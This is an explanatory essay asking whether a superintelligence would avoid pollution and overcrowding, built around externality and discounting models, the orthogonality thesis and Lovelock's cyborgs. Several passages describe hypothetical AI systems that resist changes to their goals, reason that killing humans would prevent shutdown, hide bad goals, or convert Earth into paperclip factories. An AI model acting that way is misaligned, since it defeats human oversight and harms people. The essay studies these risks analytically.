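# Would a superintelligence avoid the problems humanity has made for itself, such as overcrowding and pollution?

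## What the question asks

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Nobody has built one, though some AI companies say they aim to. Most writers on the subject mean an artificial mind that runs on computers, and they disagree about what it would do with its abilities, including how it would treat the surroundings and resources it would depend on. Humans have polluted their air and water, overcrowded their cities and run down stocks of fish and timber. The question is whether a far more intelligent mind would do the same.

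Many people's first answer is that a superintelligence would avoid these problems, and their reasoning is sensible. Pollution and overcrowding look like mistakes. People burned coal to keep warm, for example, and did not intend the smog that followed. More intelligent agents make fewer mistakes, at least foreseeable ones, so a mind far above the human level would foresee the smog and choose another source of heat. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gives this view some support. He expects a superintelligence to outperform humans at policy and long-term planning, and he lists environmental destruction among the problems it would be "capable of eliminating" if it had advanced nanotechnology.

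People have the same intuition about human intelligence. The blogger tsvibt, who works on ways to raise it, had always assumed that more of it is good for humanity (*HIA and X-risk part 1*, 2025). Several people then asked whether smarter humans would simply build dangerous AI in greater numbers.

An exchange on an internet forum dealt more directly with pollution. One participant held that pollution and the Cuban Missile Crisis came from too little intelligence. He argued that anyone who properly weighed some extra money against a ruined world would know which to choose, and that to keep choosing the money would be greed or insanity. Another participant granted that cleverer people would handle today's problems better if society stayed the same, but said they would also invent more complicated organisations, laws and financial contracts, which would go wrong in new ways. A further reply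 was that entirely selfish and entirely rational actors would doom the planet if others let them. The first participant seems to have pictured a single person who takes the money and also lives in the ruined world, while the last reply fits a world of many actors, where most of the damage each one does falls on others.

### Intelligence and wisdom

The answer depends largely on what "intelligence" means. Two computer scientists, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, examined more than 70 definitions and proposed their own, which *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The agent must have some goal, because without one its intelligence would have no observable consequences, as *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* points out, but the definition doesn't specify which goal. Bostrom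 (2012) goes further in *The Superintelligent Will* with his orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

Writers use "intelligence" in different senses. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on Bostrom's 2014 book about superintelligence, finds three in the book: the ability to do most of the mental tasks that humans do, a quantity measurable on a single scale, and skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) distinguish "general" from "instrumental" intelligence. They argue that the usual case for AI as a threat to human survival needs general intelligence in one premise and instrumental intelligence in the other, so the conclusion does not follow. For the question about pollution, skill at prediction and planning is the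 natural sense to use, because an agent needs that skill to foresee problems of its own making. A richer sense, in which an intelligent agent also asks whether its goals are worth having, would make a hopeful answer easier to reach, but partly by definition.

An early definition of superintelligence, in Bostrom's (1998) *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, requires it to far surpass the best human brains in "general wisdom" as well as in scientific creativity and social skills. Bostrom kept the phrase "general wisdom" in 2003. Most people would hesitate to call someone wise who poisoned their own well. If the definition includes wisdom in this everyday sense, a mind that pollutes its own surroundings is not a superintelligence, so the definition settles part of the answer. This offers little reassurance, because a machine might outdo every scientist and strategist without being wise, and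 it would be just as dangerous under another name.

Bostrom did not treat the phrase "general wisdom" as reassurance. The same 2003 paper describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, which resists every attempt to change that goal and turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. For this example to fit the paper's definition, "general wisdom" must mean something like good judgement about facts and means. A later wording by Bostrom, which Wilks (2019) quotes in a public lecture, omits wisdom and refers to intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds "across many very general cognitive ...". That wording leaves open whether a superintelligence would avoid the problems humanity has made for itself.

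Bostrom's early definition of superintelligence excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do many things that no single person can, but he says they are not integrated enough to count as intellects. Humanity as a whole is no better integrated, and no single mind considered the smog and chose it. Using human pollution to predict what a cleverer mind would do therefore compares a group with an individual, and some of the group's problems come from its being a group.

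### Why pollution is seldom a simple mistake

Suppose a factory lets its waste run into a river, and the waste costs a fishing village downstream £100,000 a year in lost catch. A filter would cost the factory £60,000 a year. Without it, the factory is £60,000 a year richer, but the factory and village together are £40,000 a year worse off than they could be. Economists call the village's loss an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the one who acts. The manager may know all these figures exactly, and a more intelligent manager would face the same ones. He would fit the filter if he cared about the village or if somebody made him pay for the lost fish.

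Now let the harm fall on the polluters themselves. Ten identical factories stand on a slow stretch of the river, and each of them both draws its water there and discharges its waste there. The waste of any one factory adds 10 a year to the water-treatment bill of every factory, its own included, so it again does 100 of damage in all. A filter still costs 60. The yearly cost to any one factory then depends on what the other nine do:

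| The other nine factories | Its cost with a filter | Its cost without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| All have filters | 60 | 10 |
| None has a filter | 150 | 100 |

Whatever the others do, a factory saves 50 by not fitting a filter, because it avoids the filter's cost of 60 and adds only 10 to its own bill. If all ten managers reason this way, each factory pays 100 a year, although each would have paid 60 if all had fitted filters. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. The outcome without filters is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. A single factory that fitted a filter would raise its costs from 100 to 150. If nine factories fitted filters, the tenth could free-ride, enjoying the shared benefit without contributing to it, and pay 10 while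 the others paid 70 each.

No manager in this story has miscalculated. The textbook *The AI Safety Book* makes the general point in its chapter *Collective Action Problems* that intelligent agents who act rationally and in their own interest can together produce outcomes that none of them wants. Ten managers of superhuman intelligence would work out the table faster, but unless they found a way to change the table, they would draw the same conclusion from it.

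Overcrowding and depletion have a similar structure. A river in a dry summer is a common-pool resource, a limited stock that many users can draw on, where whatever one takes is lost to the rest. A factory that takes extra water gets the whole benefit but bears only part of the shortage. Similarly, someone who moves to a crowded city gets the whole benefit of living there, while everyone shares the added crowding. Foresight does not always help, because a user who sees the stock running out may take more today if others will take whatever is left.

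Climate change is the largest case. An essay on climate policy, *numbers, not adjectives*, models it as a game in which players put money into a pot, the organiser doubles the pot, and everyone gets an equal share. With ten players, each pound returns only 20 pence to the person who paid it. Everyone would gain if all paid in, but each player does better by keeping their money. The essay then changes one rule, so that everyone pays only the lowest amount that anyone has offered. Each player now gets back twice what they pay, so nobody can gain by offering less than the rest. The new rule works without making the players cleverer or kinder, because it removes the reward for holding back. This suggests that the most valuable skill in a social dilemma is getting everyone to accept such a rule.

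### Three requirements

Some pollution does begin in ignorance, and the intuition is well supported in those cases. But the river example shows that knowledge isn't enough. To avoid a harm of its own making, an agent must foresee the harm, want to avoid it, and be able to avoid it, which may require cooperation if others are involved.

Intelligence, understood as skill at finding means to goals, contributes most directly to foresight, but a more intelligent agent may still fail to foresee some problems. Bostrom suggests that artificial minds may easily avoid some human errors yet be more prone to others "that not even the most hapless human would make". A more capable agent also does more, including new things, whose side effects are the hardest to predict. It could therefore fail to foresee the effects of its own actions even if it predicted the effects of human actions better than any human.

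Whether an agent wants to avoid the harm depends on its goals. An agent that gives no weight to the village has no reason to spend 60 on the village's fish, and an agent that cares little about the distant future has little reason to prevent a harm that will arrive late. The agent must also care enough about the harm to pay for preventing it. If each filter cost 120 a year, a single owner of all ten factories would pay 1,200 for filters to prevent 1,000 of damage to the factories, and on those figures alone would do better to put up with the dirty water. Some pollution would therefore remain even under perfect management, so its presence would not by itself prove that anyone had made a mistake.

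If one agent owns all the factories, it can order pollution filters for them. Ten separate owners need an agreement, a way to check that each is keeping it, and something that makes breaking it unprofitable. Intelligence may help them design all this, but it may also help one of them cheat without the others noticing.

### Whose harm, and how many agents

The question could be whether a superintelligence would harm itself or its own kind, as humans have harmed humans, or whether it would spare humans the pollution and crowding they suffer now. People who expect a superintelligence to take good care of its environment often move from the first question to the second without noticing. But a computer does not drink or breathe, so polluted water and air might not harm it as they harm humans. It also matters whether there is one superintelligence or many.

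In the river example, if filters cost 60 a year per factory, a single superintelligence that owns all ten factories and needs clean water to run them will fit the filters, because they cost it 600 a year and save it 1,000. The village downstream gets cleaner water as a by-product. If the waste instead kills fish but leaves machinery unharmed, the same owner gains nothing from filters, even though it foresees the damage. It does itself no harm by polluting, and the village's losses count only if the owner's goals give them weight. If the waste is of the first kind but each factory belongs to a different superintelligence that cares only about its own costs, each faces the choice in the table. Unless they can bind one another to an agreement, all ten pay 100 when they could have paid 60. They harm themselves as well as the village, even though they foresee it.

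The paperclip maker is the most extreme example of the difference between the two readings. It might use energy and materials without waste for as long as it existed. For humans, the result would be a planet turned into factories, but to the machine this would not be pollution.

A large population of superintelligences is plausible. Bostrom notes that once one artificial mind exists, another copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it, so there could soon be a great many of them, although it might be more efficient to put all the computing power into one. They would be overcrowded if there were too many copies for the available machines and electricity. A thousand copies could act much like the single owner of the ten factories if they all wanted the same state of the world, but they would be in the position of the separate owners if each wanted resources for itself.

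### Evidence about a mind that does not yet exist

Nobody can observe a superintelligence, so all the evidence is indirect, and each kind has a weakness. A theoretical argument, such as the ten-factory calculation, can show that an outcome follows from certain assumptions, and so that high intelligence alone does not rule it out, but it cannot show how often those assumptions will hold. Wilks complains that Bostrom calls AI dangerous without diagnosing the field's methods, goals and successes in detail. History offers real pollution and real remedies over long periods, but all of it comes from one species with evolved motives, and Bostrom warns against assuming that artificial minds would resemble human or animal ones. Experiments with people can compare more and less intelligent players under the same rules, though only up to the level of the cleverest volunteer. Researchers can also run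 such experiments with AI agents and repeat them when a stronger model appears, but the games are much simpler than the world, and the agents are not superintelligences. Incidents with AI systems in ordinary use have real stakes, but the conditions are not controlled, and the public hears mostly about the ones that went badly.

Writers on AI risk disagree about how far argument can go without experiment. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay for the company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that critics who say their work will destroy the world offer no standard argument or single text to answer. A reader replied that they were wrong to accept only empirical evidence. Each side is partly right about pollution and overcrowding. The arithmetic of the ten factories needs no experiment, but it can't show that superintelligences would be in the factories' position with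 no way out. The nearest available test of that claim is how people and present AI agents behave in similar positions.

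## Theory: does more intelligence bring better goals?

A mind can foresee a harm without wanting to prevent it. Whether more intelligence would make it want to depends on the kind of goal. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. An angler who loves a river wants it clean for its own sake, while a factory owner might want clean water only to protect his machinery. A more intelligent owner would notice sooner that dirty water was ruining the machinery, so intelligence improves instrumental goals. Philosophers disagree about whether it also improves final goals.

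### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis holds that more intelligence need not bring better goals. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, because a search for good plans can serve any goal. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, because the goal itself takes up memory, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is logically possible, so it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy.

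David Hume's theory of motivation supports the thesis. Hume held that a belief cannot move anyone to act unless they also have some desire. On that view, a machine could believe that poisoning a river is wrong and poison it anyway. Bostrom argues that the thesis can hold even if Hume is wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves, because a machine might have stronger desires that override those beliefs, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them.

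Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from a richer notion of rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, a planner who cared about every year up to 2100 and none after it would willingly leave behind any waste that did no damage until after 2100.

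Bostrom's Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He concedes that it is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others would take planets' worth of material just to write down. He claims that, apart from these exceptions, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

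Armstrong starts with agents that exist only in theory. Mathematicians have described an ideal agent called AIXI, which is better than any other at maximising whatever reward signal it receives, and any measurable goal can supply the signal. Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculations. But suppose AIXI tried to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would serve the same goal. Armstrong points out that anyone who thinks such a machine is impossible must also think that a determined human society with a million years and vast resources would fail to build one.

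He then argues that people who could build a human-level machine could presumably give it any goal that some human has had, and human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers. They could go further by copying the way a job or a threat gets someone to work hard at a task that means nothing to them. If one part of a program rewarded or punished another according to how well it served a goal, the whole program would pursue that goal.

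Armstrong imagines an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. A less intelligent machine with its own goal could ask the oracle where each option would lead and pick the best, so the pair would act as a superintelligence with that goal. In the river example, the oracle would give excellent answers both to a manager who asked how to keep the fish alive at the lowest cost and to one who asked how to get the most output before the river dies.

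The argument from AIXI comes close to assuming its conclusion, because AIXI is by definition a maximiser of whatever signal it receives. The argument from the oracle is harder to dismiss, because a critic has to say either that nobody could build an oracle or that a mind could not become so good at prediction without acquiring goals of its own. Armstrong acknowledges that his arguments do not prove the thesis for machines that people could actually build. For those, he claims only that high intelligence constrains goals very little.

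*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the modest claim that intelligence does not guarantee good motives, and then reasoning as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. The criticism is fair, because the orthogonality thesis says only that such a mind is possible, and it could still be very unlikely. The thesis does count against the common view that a superintelligence would inevitably look after its surroundings. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis in this weaker form, saying that training a system to be very good at choosing means to an end does not guarantee that it will want human welfare or the moral good.

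*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) calls the hopeful view the "intelligence-completeness thesis", which holds that wisdom is only intelligence with more computing power and better data. The paper grants that smarter systems do, on average, take better account of the distant future and of the people they affect. But it argues that if intelligence implied wisdom, the orthogonality thesis would be false. This argument will not persuade anyone who already doubts the orthogonality thesis. The paper's concession matters more, because intelligence and good goals could often go together even if neither guarantees the other.

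### What counts as pollution

A substance is a pollutant only to the things it harms. More than two billion years ago, microbes called cyanobacteria began to fill the air with oxygen, a waste product of using sunlight to make their food. The oxygen poisoned many other organisms, and the descendants of some survivors still live in mud and other places without oxygen. Animals, which evolved much later, need oxygen to live. Even if a cyanobacterium had been intelligent enough to foresee all this, it would have had no obvious reason to stop, because it could tolerate the oxygen and needed the food.

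Oxygen is a minor nuisance for a computer because it rusts steel and feeds fires. The best air for a society of machines might be cool, dry, free of dust and salt, and too thin in oxygen for people to breathe. Such machines would guard against heat and acid fumes, which damage circuits. They could keep the planet clean by their own standards while ignoring pesticides in the groundwater or mercury in fish.

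Bostrom writes that it would not be surprising if an evolved alien cared about food, air, temperature and injury, but that an artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake. It would still care about some of them as means. An agent can usually do more for a future goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to protect the machinery and power supply it runs on. Theory therefore supports the common intuition that a superintelligence would want to avoid harming itself, at least for most goals.

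The reason has limits, though. Bostrom notes that software can copy itself or move to another machine, so it may care little about any particular piece of hardware. An agent that can leave might use up a site and move on. An agent that wants to survive may also fail to. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that every major ability that general intelligence brings can also cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by accident, in machines as much as in people. It also considers the objection that a sufficiently advanced intelligence might prevent extinction, for example by deflecting asteroids and limiting climate change.

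None of this gives the machine a reason to spare the village downstream. It would have one if its needs overlapped with the villagers'.

### Lovelock and the cool planet

The scientist James Lovelock thought that the goals of humans and a superintelligence would overlap where it matters most. He was known for the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things and their planet form a single system that keeps conditions fit for life. In his book *Novacene* (2019), he predicted an age of electronic beings far more intelligent than humans, which he called cyborgs, and expected them to help save the Earth from overheating.

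Lovelock's argument begins with the Sun, which is slowly growing hotter. In The MIT Press Reader's *Gaia's Fever*, he warns that an old planet near a middle-aged star has little margin for accidents. An asteroid or a volcano could kill so much life that the survivors could not restore the system, and the Earth would soon become too hot for life. Cyborgs would also need to keep cool, and he believed they could not do so alone. He compared a slate roof with a nearby conifer on a hot day, the NZ Herald reports. The tree stays cooler because it evaporates water, and life in the sea cools the oceans in a similar way. Machines would therefore need the living world, and in Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* he rules out a war between humans and machines "because we need each other".

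This argument does not require the machines to be kind, because a cool planet would be an instrumental goal for them. Lovelock could accept the whole orthogonality thesis and still expect them to protect the climate. But his argument depends on the Gaia hypothesis, which many people have never believed, as Noema's *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* acknowledges. To show how Gaia could work, Lovelock and a colleague wrote a computer simulation of a planet with only black and white daisies. When the planet's star grows hotter, white daisies spread and reflect more light, which cools the planet. When the star cools, black daisies spread and warm the planet. The daisies need no foresight to do this, but a machine that wanted a more reflective planet could replace them with white paint.

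Replacements of this kind make it less certain that a cool planet would also be a clean one. Lovelock expected the cyborgs to alter the climate by other means as well, according to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*. Scientists have proposed cooling the Earth by spreading reflective sulphur particles high in the atmosphere. Sulphur particles from chimneys also cool the Earth somewhat, but they damage people's lungs. A machine that cared only about temperature might therefore have a reason to keep this pollution.

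The argument gives cyborgs a reason to protect living things only so far as they help with the cooling. They would protect forests and plankton for as long as these did the job with fewer resources than machinery, but not a rare frog whose disappearance left the temperature unchanged. Humans have an even weaker claim to protection. In *James Lovelock*, a BBC Science Focus interview, he says humans contribute more through intelligence than metabolism. The cyborgs would be more intelligent than humans, so that contribution would soon be unnecessary. According to The Economist, Lovelock allowed that cyborgs might keep people as pets or put them on show, as Kew Gardens does with plants.

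At first, machines and people would need each other, because people would still make the chips and run the power stations. Once machines could maintain themselves, his argument would give them reason to protect only the planet's temperature and whatever helped to control it. A shared interest in a cool planet has not stopped humans from heating it for two centuries.

### Could it reason its way to better goals?

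A more ambitious hope is that a superintelligence would see that its goals were bad and change them. In the usual stories, a chess computer becomes dangerous when it starts to think beyond the board, about its electricity supply or its opponent's weaknesses. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a mind that can do this would not also ask whether winning is worth the trouble. In their example of a superintelligent player of the board game Go, theorists allow it to conclude that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but don't seem to allow it to conclude that some things matter more than winning. Müller and Cannon call this limit arbitrary, and they observe that humans do reflect on their goals and revise them.

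Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that the machine could have all these thoughts but doubts that they would change its final goal. Suppose that a machine built to maximise paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the one it has is the number of paperclips, so it should almost always keep its current goal. If it switched because ecosystems are worthier, paperclips were never its only final goal.

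He describes one exception, in which pressure from another agent could change the paperclip maker's goal even though its own reflection could not. A more powerful machine that wants to preserve ecosystems threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and its paperclips, but offers to maintain a mountain of paperclips if the paperclip maker becomes a conservationist. The paperclip maker agrees because that produces more paperclips.

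Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a fixed final goal. He says he would be wrong only if there were an objective truth about right and wrong, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn it, and learning it compelled the agent to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that all three are true but does not put the probability at zero.

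The claim about action is the hardest to defend. Müller and Cannon cite a tradition, going back to Kant, in which really knowing that an act is right gives a person some motive to do it. They also mention weakness of will, in which someone sees what is right but lacks the motivation to do it. Many people believe they ought to fly less and still book the flight. Even if moral knowledge always brings some motive, it may be too weak to outweigh the cost of a filter. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if there are objective moral values, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will follow them whether or not its designers want it to. But it also notes that moral laws, unlike physical ones, can be broken. If so, the AI could know the moral law and still break it.

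Bostrom also replies that even if anyone who fully understood a moral truth would act on it, a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever ability is needed to understand it fully. In 2003 he wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, so far as ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its motives would be up to its designers.

A true morality would not necessarily favour clean rivers either. Häggström recalls a suggestion in Bostrom's book on superintelligence that, if pleasure were the only good, a perfectly moral machine would have reason to turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which might leave no rivers. People also disagree about what they should value. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) casts doubt on the idea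 that all moral disagreements come from misunderstanding or a lack of time and computing power. An angler and a factory worker could agree on every fact about a river and still want different things for it.

The most detailed case for convergence, *Superintelligence as superethical* (Steve Petersen, 2016), avoids the question of objective moral truth. It starts from the fact that most goals are vague. Even "make paperclips" leaves open whether the goal covers staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that can never hold paper because no paper or people are left after the machine has used them up. Nobody could settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is. To learn this, it would need a standard of success, but if that standard were another goal, that goal would be its real final goal. Petersen's proposed standard is coherence, meaning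 that the machine would adjust its goals and beliefs until they fitted together, as people do when they work out what they really want.

A coherent agent needs goals that stay consistent over time, or its plans will undo one another. Petersen argues that because software can split and copy itself, the machine would see no sharp line between its own future self and a successor that carried on its project. It would also see that it was carrying on its designers' project, and that their intentions had helped determine its goal. The designers' aims were connected to other people's in the same way. In Petersen's view, a machine that tried to fit all these goals together would be reasoning ethically. It would give weight to the village's fish even if nobody had programmed it to.

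Petersen's argument is weakest at the step from learning other people's goals to sharing them. A machine could discover exactly what its designers had hoped for without adopting those hopes as its own goals. Petersen acknowledges that coherence alone doesn't make goals good, and gives the example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. He relies instead on the claim that the line between one self and another is blurred, but an agent could accept this and still favour whatever continues its own project.

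He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify completely in advance, such as making copies of one exact paperclip. If such a goal could drive a superintelligence, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be highly ethical at about 30%. Even if they are, one that fitted everyone's goals together would adopt the human wish for cheap goods as well as the wish for clean water.

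### Goals learned from people

Bostrom and Armstrong wrote before today's language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to such models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. He adds that no intelligence could work without values, because it would have no way to pick out what is relevant and would face more possibilities than any computer could examine. This difficulty is known as the frame problem. His argument supports the view that intelligence and values develop together, but it does not show that the values must be kind, since a goal such as finding oil would also determine what is relevant.

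Heylighen traces values to the needs of living things, which must constantly keep themselves going. Language models have no such needs, so he concludes that they have no drive of their own to survive or to compete for resources. That would make them less dangerous to humans, but it would also leave them with no motive of their own to look after their surroundings. Any care they took would have to come from their users or from the human values they had absorbed. Those values are mixed. In Heylighen's example, people prefer goods made more sustainably, other things being equal, but they also weigh price, safety and looks, so a machine that had learned to choose as people do would sometimes pollute for the same reasons.

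Some recent papers take the behaviour of language models as evidence against the paperclip story. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that a superintelligence need not receive its goals in such a crude form, since language models already understand morality well and are much less prone to exploit a badly worded instruction. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which presents a test based on decisions that machines make in science fiction, goes further and argues that its data challenge the orthogonality thesis, because systems seem to acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence.

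These findings suggest that a machine is less likely to destroy the world by taking an order too literally. They are weaker evidence that intelligence itself improves goals. The models learned from human writing, and companies then trained them further to give acceptable answers, so their good judgement may come from the training. A system can also understand what people want without having the same goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* discusses the familiar worry that a system with bad goals would have reason to hide them.

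If good goals come from training, much depends on who does the training and what they ask for. Nicholas Agar (2016) is optimistic about this in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*. He accepts that a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would probably succeed, but thinks AI is unlikely to develop in a way that produces one. He argues that machines will gain the ability to act in the world gradually, and will be clumsy agents before they are skilled ones. His example is Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, which could name Christchurch as a city in New Zealand but could not plan a trip there. Agar thinks this slow progress gives people ample protection.

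Gradual progress lets people reject machines that harm them, but the people who choose a machine are not always the people it harms. A factory owner would soon get rid of a system that damaged the factory, though he might be content with one that ran it cheaply and let the waste flow to a village downstream.

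## Theory: would a single superintelligence plan well for the long run?

A factory owner can dump waste in a river because the harm falls on people downstream. An agent that controlled the whole world could shift harm only onto those it did not care about. Bostrom calls such an agent a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top level of a world, with no effective rivals. It could be a superintelligent machine or a world government. A singleton would not face the dilemma of the ten factories, because no competitor could take the fish or clean water it saved for later.

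The view that a superintelligence would not damage its own surroundings is therefore most plausible for a singleton. Even a singleton might do so if it cared too little about the future or failed to foresee the consequences of its actions.

### Bostrom's wise singleton

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* proposes a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains it as the level of ability above which a wise singleton could take over much of the accessible universe. A wise singleton is patient and "savvy about existential risks". *Existential Risk* defines these as risks that threaten either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development.

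Bostrom thinks the threshold is low. He argues that present-day humanity already has enough ability, and would very probably succeed if it were united, patient and careful. It could put off dangerous technologies, such as synthetic biology and machine intelligence, until it had improved its education and collective decisions. Extinction-level natural disasters are rare enough that it would have time to wait. He suggests that humans with stone axes and fire may have passed the threshold 20,000 years ago, though he grants that they had no realistic way to form a singleton. A commenter on the reading-group guide objected that those humans were far less capable than people with modern technology. Another replied that they had still spread all over the planet.

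If Bostrom is right, his argument is encouraging about singletons but gives little reason to think that more intelligence would help. People with stone axes were already intelligent enough, so humanity must lack something else, and Bostrom says that it is neither a singleton nor wise in the relevant sense. He defines a wise singleton as patient and cautious, so he assumes these traits rather than deriving them. A superintelligence could have far more ability than the threshold requires and still lack both traits, at least if the orthogonality thesis is true.

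Even a singleton that was wise in this sense could guard very carefully against extinction and still leave mercury in the lakes.

### An owner who empties its own lake

Economists describe impatience with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which an agent gives less weight to later benefits and costs. At a rate of 1%, £1 million of damage in 100 years counts the same as £370,000 of damage today. At 5%, it counts the same as only £7,600. An agent with the higher rate could foresee the damage perfectly and still refuse to spend £10,000 now to prevent it.

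The same reasoning applies to a living resource. Suppose a singleton owns a lake that can hold at most K tonnes of fish. When the lake contains x tonnes, the stock grows by rx(1 − x/K) tonnes a year, where r is the growth rate of a small population. The percentage growth rate falls as the lake fills and reaches zero at K. Suppose also that every tonne of fish is worth the same to the owner and that catching fish costs nothing.

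Leaving one more tonne in the water changes the yearly growth by r(1 − 2x/K) tonnes. The owner gains by leaving that tonne if this return is higher than its discount rate, d, and gains by catching it if the return is lower. The best stock is therefore the one at which the two are equal:

r(1 − 2x/K) = d, which gives x = (K/2)(1 − d/r).

An owner with a discount rate of almost zero would keep half of K, the stock that grows fastest and so gives the largest catch the lake can sustain. A less patient owner would keep fewer fish. For a full lake of 1,000 tonnes, with r at 5%, the best plans are:

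| Discount rate | Catch at once (tonnes) | Stock kept (tonnes) | Catch each year afterwards (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 400 | 12 |
| 3% | 800 | 200 | 8 |
| 5% or more | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The owner in the last row has calculated correctly. If it left 200 tonnes of fish in the lake, it would catch 800 tonnes at once and 8 tonnes a year for ever. At a discount rate of 5%, those yearly catches are worth only 160 tonnes today, so the plan is worth 960 tonnes, compared with 1,000 tonnes for emptying the lake.

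Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, showed that giving the fish a single owner, a common remedy for overfishing, can fail. Blue whale populations grow slowly compared with the return on other investments, so by Clark's reasoning it could be profitable for an owner to hunt them until too few remained to be worth hunting.

The result depends on its assumptions. Even a slow-growing species may survive if the last fish in a lake are hard to find, as they usually are, because catching them may cost more than they are worth. A superintelligence with better technology might find them cheaply, which would weaken this protection. Fish may also become more valuable as they become scarcer, and an owner who expects this has some reason to keep them.

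An owner may also get less benefit from each extra tonne of fish caught at once. For a case of this kind, *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, by Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, found that an interest rate above the species' growth potential makes extinction the best plan only if the stock is small to begin with. But some species cannot recover once their numbers fall below a minimum. For these, *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) found that a sole owner with a small enough starting stock does best to take everything, whatever the discount rate. A stock barely above the minimum recovers so slowly that the owner gains little by waiting. A superintelligence that took over from humans would inherit many stocks that humans had already run down, and on this model even a patient one might drive some of them extinct.

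An impatient owner who empties the lake has no fish 50 years later. Its later self is much like the village downstream from the factory, because it suffers a loss that someone else foresaw but gave little weight. Whether the owner has harmed itself depends on whether we take the earlier self's view or the later self's. Either way, any people who ate from the lake have lost their fish.

### Does intelligence bring patience?

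Greater intelligence could make an agent more patient in some ways. Someone who can only guess what will happen in 50 years has reason to give those guesses less weight, and so may act impatiently even if every year matters equally to them. A better forecaster would have less reason to discount its predictions. An agent with a 1% chance of being destroyed each year also has reason to count each year about 1% less than the one before. A singleton with no enemies and many backup copies could reduce that risk to almost nothing.

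But intelligence can also shorten an agent's horizon. The lake's owner compares the growth of its fish with what it could gain elsewhere. A superintelligence might build factories that doubled in number every ten years, a return of about 7% a year. It would have reason to sacrifice fish that grow at 5% a year, even if it cared equally about every year, unless it needed the fish for something the factories could not supply.

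An agent may also prefer earlier benefits to later ones. Because this preference is part of its final goals, better forecasts would not remove it.

Some writers hope that self-improvement would lead a superintelligence to plan well for the long run. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that self-improving systems will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, which give each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. He expects this tendency in sufficiently advanced AI of any design unless something explicitly counteracts it. Such a system would have good reason to eliminate preferences that reverse merely because time has passed, a common human weakness.

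Suppose an agent divides the value of any benefit by one plus the number of years it must wait. It can catch either 100 tonnes of fish in ten years or 150 tonnes in eleven. Today the smaller catch is worth 100/11, or about 9, and the larger is worth 150/12, or 12.5, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one. When the tenth year arrives, the smaller catch is worth 100 and the larger only 150/2, or 75, so the agent abandons its plan. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting, and many people behave in roughly this way. An agent that could rewrite its own program would foresee that it was going to abandon the plan, and could prevent this by changing how it discounts delayed benefits.

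The change would make the agent consistent, but not necessarily patient. An agent with a constant discount rate of 1% prefers the 150 tonnes both today and in ten years' time, while one with a constant rate of 60% prefers the 100 tonnes on both occasions. Neither ever changes its mind, but the second would empty the lake in the table above. Consistency also doesn't require a constant rate, as *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* points out. An agent could give each calendar year a fixed weight, with the weights falling steeply over the next ten years and gently after that, and keep to the resulting plan forever.

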